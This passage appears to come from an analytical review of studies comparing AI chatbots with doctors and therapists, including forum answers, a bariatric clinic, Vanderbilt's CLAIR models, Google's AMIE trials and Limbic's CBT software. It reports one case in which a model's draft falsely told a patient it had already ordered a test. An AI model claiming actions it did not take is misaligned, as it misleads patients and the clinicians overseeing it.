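Claude's scores are hard to interpret because it did not keep to the length limit, but GPT-4 stayed close to it and still clearly beat the physicians. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole preference for chatbots on this forum. It may explain part of it, because GPT-4 matched only the physicians' average length. Its answers were all about the same length, while the physicians' varied widely, so raters still compared some short replies with much longer ones. *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023), an earlier experiment with messages from a health system, avoided this by asking ChatGPT to match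 the word count of each human reply.

The effect of formatting can also be mistaken for an effect of length. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians compared answers from different models. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, but length no longer predicted their choices once the analysis accounted for other style features, including bold text and lists. All these answers were long, so the finding may not apply when one answer is four times the length of the other.

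A longer answer can be useful, for example when it lists warning signs that prompt someone to go to hospital in time, but doctors who must send an answer may value brevity more than doctors who only rate one. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited a model's draft replies to patients shortened them from an average of 356 characters to 264.

### Accuracy and the missing patients

Ayers and colleagues did not have raters check each answer for errors. They point out that accuracy was part of the quality rating and the overall choice, but their published examples show how easily other factors could outweigh it. On a question about a head injury, the raters gave the physician's answer a higher average quality rating (4.67 against 4.33), yet all three preferred the chatbot's answer, which had an average empathy rating of 4.67, twice the physician's.

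Another person had swallowed a toothpick. The physician replied that it had probably reached the intestines, while ChatGPT wrote that if there were no symptoms, it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. Davenport considered the physician's answer more accurate, but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's. When Chen and colleagues asked about medical accuracy separately, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in the original study, had no statistically significant lead over the physicians.

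The original study also had no patients among its raters, which matters most for empathy. Ruben and colleagues partly filled this gap by asking 1,454 American adults to imagine that they had posted one of the questions. On average, the adults rated the chatbot's answers 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' answers 2.60. Health professionals are therefore not the only people who prefer the chatbot's manner, although people imagining an illness may rate answers differently from actual patients.

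Patients can rate a chatbot's replies lower when a message calls for a medical decision. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. For patient-education questions, they gave one of the top two ratings for completeness to 33% of physicians' replies and 32% of the chatbot's. For questions about medical decisions, they did so for 45% of physicians' replies and 15% of the chatbot's. A sample made up mostly of general questions would obscure that difference.

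### Questions from a bariatric clinic

A German study of bariatric surgery, which helps people with severe obesity lose weight, avoided some of these faults. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (Vedder, Blank and colleagues, 2025) used 200 questions collected between January and May 2024, 159 from consultations and follow-up at a university hospital and 41 from patient support groups. The researchers kept the patients' wording and removed only duplicates. This makes the sample more realistic than that of *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a later comparison in which chatbots outscored experts. The researchers in that study chose questions because they expected chatbots to answer them correctly.

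Two bariatric experts split the questions between them, and GPT-4o answered the same questions in German. It was prompted to act as a bariatric expert, avoid harmful advice and admit when it did not know. A third expert graded every answer without knowing its source and corrected those that needed it. On easy and medium questions, the grader gave GPT-4o's answers the top score for overall quality more often than the experts' answers, but there was no significant difference on the 13 hard ones. Accuracy was similar throughout. Thirteen of the model's answers and nine of the experts' needed correction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of the model's answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information.

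In an anonymous online survey, 189 bariatric patients then judged the answers. Each saw ten questions, with both answers unlabelled, so about nine patients judged each question. They preferred the model's answer 64.9% of the time and the physician's 18.5%, and rated the two equally 16.6% of the time. Vedder and colleagues describe these as percentages of participants, but they probably refer to individual choices, because no whole number of patients out of 189 gives 64.9%. Excluding ties, patients preferred the model's answer about 78% of the time, almost the same rate as for ChatGPT's answers in the Reddit comparison, where raters could not declare a tie.

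The experts' answers were better evidence of professional knowledge than forum replies, but the experts still wrote them quickly. The two experts spent 219 minutes on 200 questions, or about 66 seconds per question. The paper gives average lengths of 607 characters for GPT-4o and 262 for the experts, but it averages the results for easy, medium and hard questions equally, so the 13 hard questions count as much as the 97 easy ones. Weighting by the number of questions gives about 584 and 228 characters. The model's answers were therefore 2.6 times as long overall, and three times as long on easy questions.

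Patients' detailed ratings suggest that length affected which answers they chose. The model led by 1.1 points on completeness and 0.9 on empathy, but by only 0.2 on clarity. On a separate scale where 3 meant the right length, patients rated the experts' answers too short (2.4 on average) and the model's slightly too long (3.4). The study doesn't show how many patients would have chosen the experts' answers if those had been two sentences longer.

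It is also unclear whom these patients represent. Vedder and colleagues recruited them from across Germany but don't say how. Their average age was 48, 87% were women and 12% had a university degree. People willing to read 20 answers in an online survey may like detailed written explanations more than other patients do. Men rated the physicians somewhat higher than women did and rated the model lower on empathy, so the model's lead might have been smaller in a sample with more men. The patients also judged replies to other people's questions, unlike the clinic patients who later discussed their own symptoms with AMIE.

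The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that less educated patients preferred the model more strongly. These patients rated the physicians' answers higher on empathy and completeness than most other groups did. The model's lead in empathy was 0.7 points among patients with the lowest school-leaving qualification, 1.1 among those with a university entrance qualification, and 0.8 among university graduates, so it did not consistently rise or fall with education. The paper does not report patients' overall choices by education.

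### Who the expert raters are

Expert panels in these studies are usually small and drawn from the research team. All five raters in the original forum study were among its authors, as were the three in Hannover and the single grader in the bariatric study. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased their ratings. Krichevsky and colleagues argue that only team members had the necessary expertise, but a hospital could presumably find outside physicians to read 70 answers.

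Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, recruited raters more widely. Between March and May 2025, 52 physicians each ranked three unlabelled answers to each of three questions from r/AskDocs, one written by a physician, one by GPT-4 and one by Meta AI. The physicians' answers came from a pool of highly rated ones, so they were probably better than a random forum reply. The raters still ranked GPT-4's answer above the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons (79%).

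The sample is too small to support conclusions about most regions, although the researchers emphasise that physicians' answers ranked last in every region and at every level of experience. It included 25 physicians from North America, 13 from Africa, eight from Asia and only one from Europe, who ranked answers to three questions. The paper gives two different averages for that person's ranking of Meta AI. More than half of the physicians had practised for less than five years, and only nine had practised for more than 15.

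The survey is more informative about how researchers find expert raters. Brooks and colleagues recruited physicians through professional contacts, asked them to pass the invitation on, and told them that the study compared physicians with AI. The researchers acknowledge that physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. All the participants also knew to look for AI-written answers. Surgeons were the largest group (14 of 52), followed by family doctors and anaesthetists with nine each. A surgeon may have no special expertise in a question about a rash, and physicians' preferences may depend more on how clearly an answer is written when the topic is outside their specialty.

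### A model trained on a clinic's own replies

Fine-tuning can change the length and style of a model's answers, and one early experiment shows how this affects ratings. For *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center fine-tuned LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, to draft replies to patients. They first taught it to follow instructions, then trained two versions:

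- CLAIR-Short learned from about 499,000 patient messages and the replies that Vanderbilt's clinicians had sent, which had a median length of 162 characters.
- CLAIR-Long learned from the same messages plus 5,000 exchanges from an online medical service. GPT-3.5 had rewritten the doctors' answers in these exchanges to be more informative and empathetic, which roughly doubled their median length to 1,243 characters.

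Four primary care physicians at Vanderbilt rated answers to ten patient messages without knowing the source of each answer. They scored empathy, responsiveness, accuracy and usefulness as a template for their own reply. CLAIR-Short's answers, with a median length of 200 characters, did not score significantly differently from the clinicians' own. CLAIR-Long's answers, with a median of 1,593 characters, scored significantly higher than CLAIR-Short's on empathy, accuracy and usefulness. They scored about as well as ChatGPT's on those three qualities but were less responsive to the patient's question.

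The additional examples made up only 1% of CLAIR-Long's message data, but they made its answers about eight times as long. They also raised its accuracy ratings, although both versions started from the same model. The longer answers may have contained more correct information, or physicians may have rated them as more accurate because they were fuller. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because the added examples changed the tone and content as well as the length.

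Fine-tuning on professional work thus produced answers close to the professionals' ordinary standard. Unlike the fiction models, which learned from published books, CLAIR-Short learned from messages written by busy clinicians. Liu and colleagues cite research in which primary care physicians spent an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each. The model learned the clinicians' style, and the team attributes its modest ratings to the quality of the local data.

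Ten messages and four raters from the same institution are too few to show that CLAIR-Short equals its clinicians. The researchers also report that it beat the clinicians on nine of the ten messages, but they counted the best of its three answers each time, while each clinician had only one. The researchers had chosen messages that needed little knowledge of the patient, which removed one of the clinicians' main advantages. The exception was a message about a genetic risk of iron overload, where the clinician's reply drew on the patient's recent liver tests.

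One of the highest-rated answers shows why a draft still needs checking. A patient suspected a bladder infection, and the clinician advised going to a walk-in clinic for a urine test. CLAIR-Short wrote that it had already ordered the test, but it had no means of ordering anything. Its answer ranked third out of 70, and the clinician's ranked 55th. If a doctor had sent that draft unchanged without ordering the test, the patient could have arrived at the laboratory to find no order for the test.

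## Diagnostic conversations: AMIE with patient actors and with clinic patients

Google has tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in diagnostic conversations, first with patient actors and later with patients at a Boston clinic. Unlike in the studies of written answers, where the patient's question was already complete, AMIE had to find out what was wrong by asking, and a missed question could lead to the wrong diagnosis. Google fine-tuned the first version of AMIE for medical conversation, but the versions it used in the clinic and in a 2026 video study relied on prompting and extra software.

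### Training a model to interview patients

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the first AMIE from PaLM 2, which was also the base model for Med-PaLM 2. Their training data included medical exam questions, 64 long answers to health questions, 65 clinicians' summaries of hospital notes and about 89,000 transcripts of visits to American doctors.

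Transcripts of real visits contain interruptions, slang and unexplained references, and they cover too few conditions. The team therefore had AMIE generate practice conversations:

1. AMIE wrote a patient's story for a given disease, using web search results.
2. One copy of AMIE played the patient, another played the doctor, and a third decided when the conversation was over.
3. A fourth copy, which knew the correct diagnosis, criticised the doctor's performance. The doctor then started again with the same patient. This happened twice.
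4. The team filtered out conversations in which the doctor had missed the diagnosis and fine-tuned AMIE on the rest. The new version then generated the next batch.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions.

AMIE also followed a fixed routine during live conversations. At each turn, it summarised what it knew, listed possible diagnoses and noted missing information. It then drafted a reply and revised it for accuracy, empathy and layout. The results therefore reflect both the fine-tuning and this routine. Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with doctors but not with an untuned PaLM 2 following the same routine, so their human ratings don't show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

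### Twenty doctors in a text chat

The experiment followed the format of an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which medical schools use to test students on actors. It involved 20 primary care physicians and 20 patient actors, half of each group in Canada and half in India, and 159 scenarios. For each scenario, an actor had two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician then each listed three to ten possible diagnoses and proposed a plan. Three specialists from a pool of 33, who knew the correct diagnosis but not the source, rated both sets of work.

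The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The exceptions were whether the advice on seeking more urgent or in-person care was appropriate, whether the text was free of invented statements, and whether the doctor acknowledged mistakes. Some accounts give lower counts because they describe the 2024 preprint. For example, *Human-Computer Interaction*, a literature review, lists 149 scenarios and 23 specialists, with AMIE rated higher on 28 of 32 qualities by the specialists and 24 of 26 by the actors.

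These counts overstate the independent evidence because a doctor who seems empathetic will probably also score well on listening, rapport and respect. The nine qualities in the Med-PaLM 2 study have the same problem. The diagnoses are stronger evidence. AMIE usually listed more possible diagnoses than the physicians, who averaged 5.4, but a longer list can't explain why AMIE's first choice was also correct significantly more often.

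Tu and colleagues then had AMIE make diagnoses from the transcripts of the physicians' chats. An automated grader scored these diagnoses about as high as those from AMIE's own chats, and higher than the physicians' diagnoses. The physicians had apparently asked good enough questions, and AMIE's advantage lay in interpreting the answers.

AMIE may have outscored the physicians on manner simply because its replies were much longer and more structured. Tu and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken this as a sign that the doctor had spent more time on them. Longer replies could also have revealed which partner was the machine, and the team does not report testing whether actors or specialists could tell.

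### What typing and acting leave out

Text chat put the physicians at a disadvantage. They usually take a history in person, by telephone or by video, and use text for things like repeat prescriptions and test results. In a chat, they can't hear a patient hesitate or wince, and every sympathetic remark takes time to type. The physicians had two practice sessions, while AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated chats. The setting was realistic for AMIE, because people consult chatbots by typing, but Tu and colleagues warn that it does not represent how doctors usually work.

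The actors may also have made the task easier than real patients would. They were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, so they knew how to describe a symptom and which details mattered. They worked from scripts with a correct answer, and in only 13 of the 159 scenarios did the patient have no new disease. Much of primary care consists of ruling disease out, but a system that suspects illness too readily would score only slightly worse for it in this sample. In separate simulations, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had limited English.

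Actors can judge whether a doctor was polite, but their ratings of trust are also of limited value because they have no illness to worry about and no private information to protect.

Google's researchers kept this format as they extended AMIE to new tasks. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared a Gemini-based version with 21 primary care physicians on 100 multi-visit scenarios, again with actors. Only the study by Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of clinicians treating the same real patients.

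### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

Brodeur and colleagues ran their study from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients who had booked an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit, while a physician watched by video call and could stop the chat. The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient. In October 2026, Schaekermann announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* that *The Lancet* had published the study.

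The main aim was to find out whether such chats were safe and workable, so every patient used AMIE and there was no control group. The comparison with clinicians was a secondary aim, and the sample was small:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled at the clinic | 1,452 |
| Eligible patients who agreed by telephone | 140 |
| Patients who signed the consent form and started the chat | 114 |
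| Patients who completed the chat | 100 |
| Patients who also attended the appointment | 98 |

Of the 14 patients lost during the chat, seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and five had system failures. The other two turned out to want help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for their visit. This kind of mismatch usually doesn't arise with actors who follow a script.

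The 98 patients represent about 7% of the scheduled visits and were not a random sample. They had to be adults already registered at the clinic, with English as their primary language, an account on the clinic's online portal, a computer rather than just a phone, and a single complaint. The team excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. People over 60 made more than half of all urgent care visits, but 51% of participants were under 50.

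Most of these filters probably helped AMIE. The language and computer requirements excluded people who would have struggled to type out their symptoms. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed a long time because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. Clinicians can look up medications and histories in the patient's record, but AMIE had no access to it, so a younger sample reduced one of the clinicians' main advantages. Rare or complex diagnoses were also underrepresented, making up 8% of the sample compared with 20.5% of all urgent care visits.

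Selecting registered patients may have worked against AMIE, because the clinic had their records and some already knew the clinician who saw them. Limiting the study to single complaints and excluding emergencies probably made the cases easier for both sides, which leaves less room for one to do better. Participants may also have been unusually interested in AI, since 37% used a chatbot several times a week. That could have made them more skilled at using AMIE and more generous in rating it.

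The exclusions matter most for the findings on safety. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but with 100 chats, the true rate of stops among patients screened this carefully could still be as high as about 3%. The supervisors made clarifying or corrective remarks in three cases, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the journal version, reports that supervisors corrected or supplemented up to six chats.

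### How accurate were AMIE's diagnoses?

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The match was among the first three items for 73 patients and at the top for 55 (56%). The 90% figure counts a match anywhere on a list of up to seven possibilities. Such a list is useful as a reminder, but the clinician still has to work out which possibility is right.

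AMIE may have influenced some of the final diagnoses that the researchers used to assess it. The three physicians who later established these diagnoses from patients' records did not see AMIE's output. But 35 patients had no diagnostic test or specialist opinion, so their final diagnosis was what the clinician had concluded at the visit, and that clinician may have read AMIE's suggestions first. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits and had read the transcript or summary before 44 of them. In 25 of those 44 cases, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

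This can't explain most of the 90%, because AMIE's accuracy was also high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, though somewhat lower than for the others. The larger problem is that there is no comparable figure for the clinicians, since Brodeur and colleagues did not report how often the clinicians' lists included the final diagnosis. For the 35 patients without further evidence, the clinicians would have been right by definition.

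### Making the two sets of work look alike

To compare AMIE with the clinicians, the team had physicians rate both sets of diagnoses and plans without knowing their source:

1. Three researchers extracted the clinicians' diagnoses and plans from the medical records. AMIE had written its own plan after each chat, which neither the patient nor the clinician had seen.
2. The team cut both lists of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one. AMIE's list was usually the one that lost items.
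3. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote all the diagnoses and plans to sound like a chatbot. Every plan had to contain exactly two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps, each 10 to 20 words long.
4. The team checked 270 of the resulting texts for changes in meaning.
5. Three physicians, from a group of eight, rated both sets for each patient in random order. They scored each set separately, compared the two side by side and guessed which was AMIE's. The team used the middle of the three ratings.

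The template can also distort the plans. The prompt required Gemini to add and remove nothing, but also to give two steps of each kind. If a clinician recommends rest and no tests, Gemini must still produce two diagnostic steps. If a plan includes five tests, Gemini must fit them into two short sentences. Good practice includes knowing when not to order a test, and the template may have hidden some of the differences between the two sides in this skill.

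The audit's detailed results cover 30 AMIE texts and 30 clinician texts. Reviewers found no clinically significant changes in the clinicians' texts, but in AMIE's they recorded one case of added information and two of altered information. If these were three different texts, rewriting changed the information in one in ten of AMIE's texts. Nobody knows whether the changes helped or hurt AMIE's ratings.

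The table gives the average separate ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, calculated from the published counts.

| Quality | AMIE | Clinicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | 4.38 | 4.54 | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of plan | 4.44 | 4.69 | 0.1 |
| Safety of plan | 4.79 | 4.84 | 1.0 |
| Practicality of plan | 4.66 | 4.93 | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of plan | 4.48 | 4.85 | 0.004 |

In the side-by-side comparison, the physicians considered the lists of diagnoses equal for 67 patients, and preferred the clinician's for 18 and AMIE's for 13. They considered the plans equal for 47 patients, and preferred the clinician's for 26 and AMIE's for 25.

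Brodeur and colleagues describe the overall quality as similar, which fits the side-by-side results. But the clinicians had the higher average on all five separate ratings, and a difference that isn't significant in 98 patients may still be real. The team also corrected for testing five qualities at once by multiplying each p-value by five, which reduces false positives but makes real differences easier to miss. If the published p-values include this correction, as the value of 1.0 for safety suggests, the uncorrected p-value for appropriateness was about 0.02.

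### Unequal information

The clinicians had much more information than AMIE, which had only the typed conversation. They could read the patient's medical history and examine the patient, or at least speak with them by video or telephone. Many had also read AMIE's interview and its list of possible diagnoses, so the comparison was often between AMIE alone and clinicians who had its help.

Brodeur and colleagues argue that AMIE was right to consider more possibilities because it had less information, and that this made its plans less practical and more expensive. This is plausible, since a doctor who has looked into a painful ear may not need to order anything, while a system that can't look has to allow for several causes. The practicality rating also covered how easily the plan could be carried out "given the context of our health system", which the clinic's own staff knew from daily experience.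 The clinicians' higher ratings are good evidence that their plans were more usable, but not that they would have reasoned better than AMIE from the same information.

The shared transcript may also have made the clinicians and AMIE look more alike, because a clinician who adopts one of AMIE's suggestions produces a list closer to AMIE's, and evaluators are then more likely to rate the two lists as equal. Withholding the transcript from a random half of the clinicians would have shown how large this effect was.

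The clinicians also differed in training. Of the 100 patients who completed the chat, 62 had appointments with senior physicians, 26 with doctors still in training and 12 with nurse practitioners. The doctors in training settled their plans with a senior physician. This mix fairly represents the clinic's ordinary care, but results pooled across the three groups don't show how AMIE compares with experienced physicians.

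### Did the evaluators know which was which?

The blinding was partly broken. The evaluators guessed correctly for 59% of all patients (95% interval 49% to 69%). That interval includes 50%, but coin tosses would have been correct for only 42% of the patients, because the evaluators made a guess for only 84% of them. Of the roughly 82 guesses, about 58 were right, or 71%, with an interval from roughly 60% to 80%. The blinding index that Petroff and colleagues recommend, where 0 means perfect blinding, subtracts the share of patients with wrong guesses from the share with correct ones, which gives 0.59 − 0.25 = 0.34. The blinding held better than in the experiment with AI-written research proposals, where the index was about 0.51.

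These figures appear to reflect the majority guess of three evaluators for each patient. If the three guessed independently, each would need to be right only about 64% of the time for the majority to be right 71% of the time. A typical evaluator may therefore have had only a modest ability to identify the source.

Better formatting might not have prevented this. A plan that responds to a physical examination finding probably came from a clinician, and no template can hide that without removing medical content. The team did not report why the evaluators guessed as they did.

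### Evaluators who were also authors

Partial unblinding matters more when the evaluators have an interest in the result. The initials the paper gives for its eight evaluators all match names on its author list. Six of these authors worked at the medical center where the study took place. The evaluators may have wanted AMIE to do well because they were authors, and those six may also have favoured the local style of practice because the clinicians were their colleagues. Some evaluators had also supervised AMIE's chats, though none evaluated a chat they had supervised. Outside physicians with no part in the project could have rated the same anonymous texts.

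The evaluators also rated AMIE's conversations, and gave the top rating for empathy in 92 of 98 cases. The patients gave lower ratings than the evaluators for how well AMIE addressed their concerns, checked their understanding, showed empathy and looked after their welfare. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy, although most would have been happy to use it again.

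Brodeur and colleagues suggest that physicians may have been impressed because they know how often doctors interrupt patients or miss parts of their history. Patients had other concerns, including where their data would go. They also tended to give lower ratings than actors did in earlier AMIE studies, especially on trust, as one would expect if actors have no private information to protect. So neither physicians nor actors are good substitutes for patients on this question. Nobody rated the clinicians' conversations on the same scales, so the study can't show whether patients preferred AMIE's manner to the clinicians'.

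Halfway through the study, after 50 chats, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the main results average over both models and might not hold for either one alone.

AMIE's clear lead over doctors in the first study thus did not reappear in the clinic. Any of several other changes could have narrowed the gap, so we can't conclude that using actors had made AMIE look better than it was. In the clinic study, the clinicians could speak with and examine their patients, many had AMIE's notes, and the evaluators saw shortened lists and rewritten plans. AMIE also ran on a newer model without medical fine-tuning.

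### Video consultations

A later experiment removed much of the handicap of typing by letting physicians see and hear the patient. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (August 2026), Nagda, Lee and colleagues compared AMIE with ten American primary care physicians. Fifteen professional actors played 100 scenarios, each with a physician by video, with AMIE by video and with AMIE by text. Twenty other physicians rated the recordings and the written diagnoses and plans, partly with a 20-point checklist for each scenario.

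The video version of AMIE combined three prompted components built on Gemini 3 models. One spoke with the patient, one planned what to ask next, and one monitored the video and audio for signs such as a cough or a limited range of movement.

| Human ratings | AMIE by video | Physicians by video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 98% | 90% |
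| Checklist: history-taking | 86% | 78% |
| Checklist: observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Checklist: overall | 83% | 68% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for the first three diagnoses. The actors preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition. They tended to prefer the physicians for building rapport and partnership, but this difference was not statistically significant.

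AMIE's lead was largest on observation and examination, because the physicians often asked about a symptom, whereas AMIE had the patient perform a movement on camera. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether these extra examinations justify the patient's time and effort. A checklist that gives points for these examinations favors thoroughness, much as the graders of written health answers favored completeness. AMIE's lead in diagnosis is less open to this objection, and it suggests that having to type was not the only reason doctors did worse than AMIE in the first study.

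The conditions were still not normal for the physicians, who had to turn their cameras off because AMIE had no face. This removed eye contact and facial expressions, which help build rapport. The blinding was also weak because AMIE's synthetic voice sounded different from a human one.

Nagda and colleagues separately used a language model to grade AMIE's responses to short clips. The full system scored 59%, compared with 42% for the speaking component alone. It scored only 3% on nystagmus (rapid involuntary eye movements), 24% on tremors and 29% on recognising a patient's emotional state. No physicians took this test, so its scores can't be compared with the human ratings. But it covers signs, such as nystagmus, that the comparison with physicians could not, because the scenarios included only what actors can perform. Actors also can't produce a rash on request, and skin problems accounted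 for 13 of the 98 patients in Boston.

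## Psychotherapy: live text sessions rated by clinicians and by the people in them

In psychotherapy, the conversation is the treatment, so raters have no separate diagnosis to check, unlike the raters of AMIE. They can rate how skilfully the therapist worked or how the session felt, but neither rating measures whether the client got better. Limbic, a London company that sells AI to mental health services, collected both kinds of rating in a randomised experiment. It looked for evidence of recovery in the records of people using its app.

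In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), 227 people took part in live, unscripted sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people question unhelpful thoughts and change habits that keep a problem going. The therapist was a standalone language model, the same model with Limbic's software around it, or a licensed human. Twenty-two clinicians then rated anonymised transcripts without knowing which type of therapist had led each session. They scored the models with Limbic's software above both the human therapists and the standalone models. The participants rated the AI and human therapists about equally.

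### Software that decides what the model should do

Limbic calls its software a cognitive layer. It sits between the client and the language model, and Limbic's *Our Science* explains how it handles a message:

1. It checks the client's message for risk, and can refer someone who seems to be in danger to a person instead of letting the model reply.
2. Machine-learning models trained on clinical data analyse the message, and the layer gives the language model relevant clinical information and instructions.
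3. The language model writes a reply.
4. The layer checks that the reply is safe, clinically sound and in line with the instructions.

According to Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial*, the layer also takes each session through five stages: setting an agenda, gathering information, formulating the problem, working on it and closing. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, agreed with the host of The Healthtech Podcast that the layer makes the decisions and the language model holds the conversation.

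So parts of the layer are trained, but Limbic doesn't describe any fine-tuning of the language model itself. The team tried the layer with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, and it improved all four about equally. Like the results for later versions of AMIE, these results are evidence about a general model inside specialised software, not about fine-tuning.

### Scoring a session of CBT

The clinicians used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of how competently a therapist delivers CBT. Its usual form has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66. One item covers whether therapist and client agreed on an agenda of specific problems and kept to it. Another covers guided discovery, or helping clients reach their own conclusions through questions. If a client concludes from an unanswered email that a colleague dislikes them, a therapist who asks what else might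 explain the silence scores higher on this item than one who argues against the conclusion.

The models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than the standalone models. The size of that gap is hard to judge because a percentage depends on where the scale starts. For example, an average of 40 against 28 is a lead of 43%, but if the 11 items ran from 1 to 7 instead of 0 to 6, the scores would be 51 and 39, and the lead would be 31%. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that clinicians preferred the models with the layer to the standalone ones 82.7% of the time, which is a simpler figure to interpret.

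The scale suits Limbic's software because it gives points for structure, and the software's layer makes sure that every session has an agenda and a proper close. Timoshenko and colleagues' marketing model had a similar advantage, because its judges shared the conventions it had learned. The test was still reasonable, since Limbic did not invent the scale and human CBT therapists learn to work in the same way. But a therapist who abandons the agenda because the client has just mentioned a death in the family may lose points for a good decision. Limbic's lead over the standalone models also depends on how those models were prompted. Simple instructions to set an agenda, ask before advising and agree on a task for the week might have closed part of the gap.

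In an earlier survey, described in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), 75 mental health professionals and trainees used the same scale to rate two text sessions, one by ChatGPT and one by a human therapist. The therapist scored higher, but with only one session on each side, this is weak evidence about ChatGPT or therapists in general.

### The top tenth of 26 sessions

Limbic claims that 74.3% of the AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. Emora Health and *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* (2026), a blog post about the study, both report that the human group consisted of six therapists and 26 sessions, so the threshold lies at about the third-best human session.

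Twenty-six sessions is very little data for setting a threshold. If they were an independent random sample of all the sessions such therapists might give, the third-best could fall anywhere from about the 75th to the 98th percentile of that larger set (a 95% interval). The "top 10%" could therefore be anything from about the top 25% to the top 2%.

The sessions were not independent either, because each therapist gave about four of them on average. If 30% of the variation in scores came from differences between therapists, the 26 sessions would carry about as much information as

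26 / [1 + (26/6 − 1) × 0.3] = 13 independent sessions.

One excellent therapist could have conducted all three of the best sessions and set the threshold alone. Without that therapist, the AI's 74.3% might have been 85% or 90%, and adding a second therapist as good might have lowered it.

The AI very probably outscored these six therapists on the clinicians' ratings, even though the threshold is weak. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, having 74.3% of AI sessions above the human 90th percentile would put the average AI session about 1.9 standard deviations above the average human one. Even if the threshold was really the 75th percentile, the gap would still be large, at about 1.3 standard deviations. It is less clear how well six people represent the profession. A comparison of average scores, with an interval that allowed for the number of therapists,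 would have been less memorable but easier to interpret.

### What each group of raters could judge

A clinician reading a transcript can see whether the therapist tested a belief or just reassured the client, and whether the suggested exercise followed from the problem. Most clients can't judge this because they don't know what a good CBT session should contain. But clients are better judges of whether a question felt intrusive, whether they held something back, and whether the exercise could fit into their week, because the transcript doesn't show these things.

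The participants rated therapeutic alliance, the sense of trust and of working together with the therapist. The clinicians' preference for the AI is compatible with the participants' lack of preference, because a session can follow the method more closely without feeling warmer or more useful to the person in it. Each participant also had only one session to judge, whereas clinicians read several transcripts and could compare them.

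Participants' ratings were "statistically indistinguishable", but the study may have been too small to detect a moderate preference for either side. If each participant had one session and half of the 201 people who did not see a human therapist got the AI with the layer, the study compared about 26 ratings with 100, and the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.43 standard deviations either way. The result is also limited to people who had not been told who their therapist was. Lamm (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, cites studies in which people trusted replies less when they were labeled as AI.

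### Typing, volunteers and a company's own test

All the sessions took place in text. People use Limbic's app this way, but text puts therapists at the same disadvantage as the doctors in the first AMIE study, and it may lower their scores on a scale made for judging spoken therapy. AMIE kept its lead in diagnosis when doctors switched to video, so the text format doesn't necessarily explain Limbic's result. But there is no such test for Limbic, and losing the use of their voice may hurt therapists more than diagnosticians.

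According to Emora Health, the participants were adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* summarises a critique by the neuroscientist Michael Halassa, who objected that they knew they were evaluating agents and had not come for treatment. This matters because much of a therapist's skill goes into working with clients who are hostile, miss appointments or don't do the exercises, and a volunteer in a one-off session is unlikely to behave in these ways. Unlike the AMIE actors, the participants had real symptoms, but they had less at stake than patients.

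Limbic's researchers led the study, and the company's chief executive is a co-author. Therapist Brief's newsletter for therapists, *When AI Meets CBT*, argues that industry research can still be valid but needs independent replication. The study's design limits the company's influence on the result. Emora Health describes the trial as preregistered. The clinicians used an established scale and did not know which transcripts came from Limbic's product.

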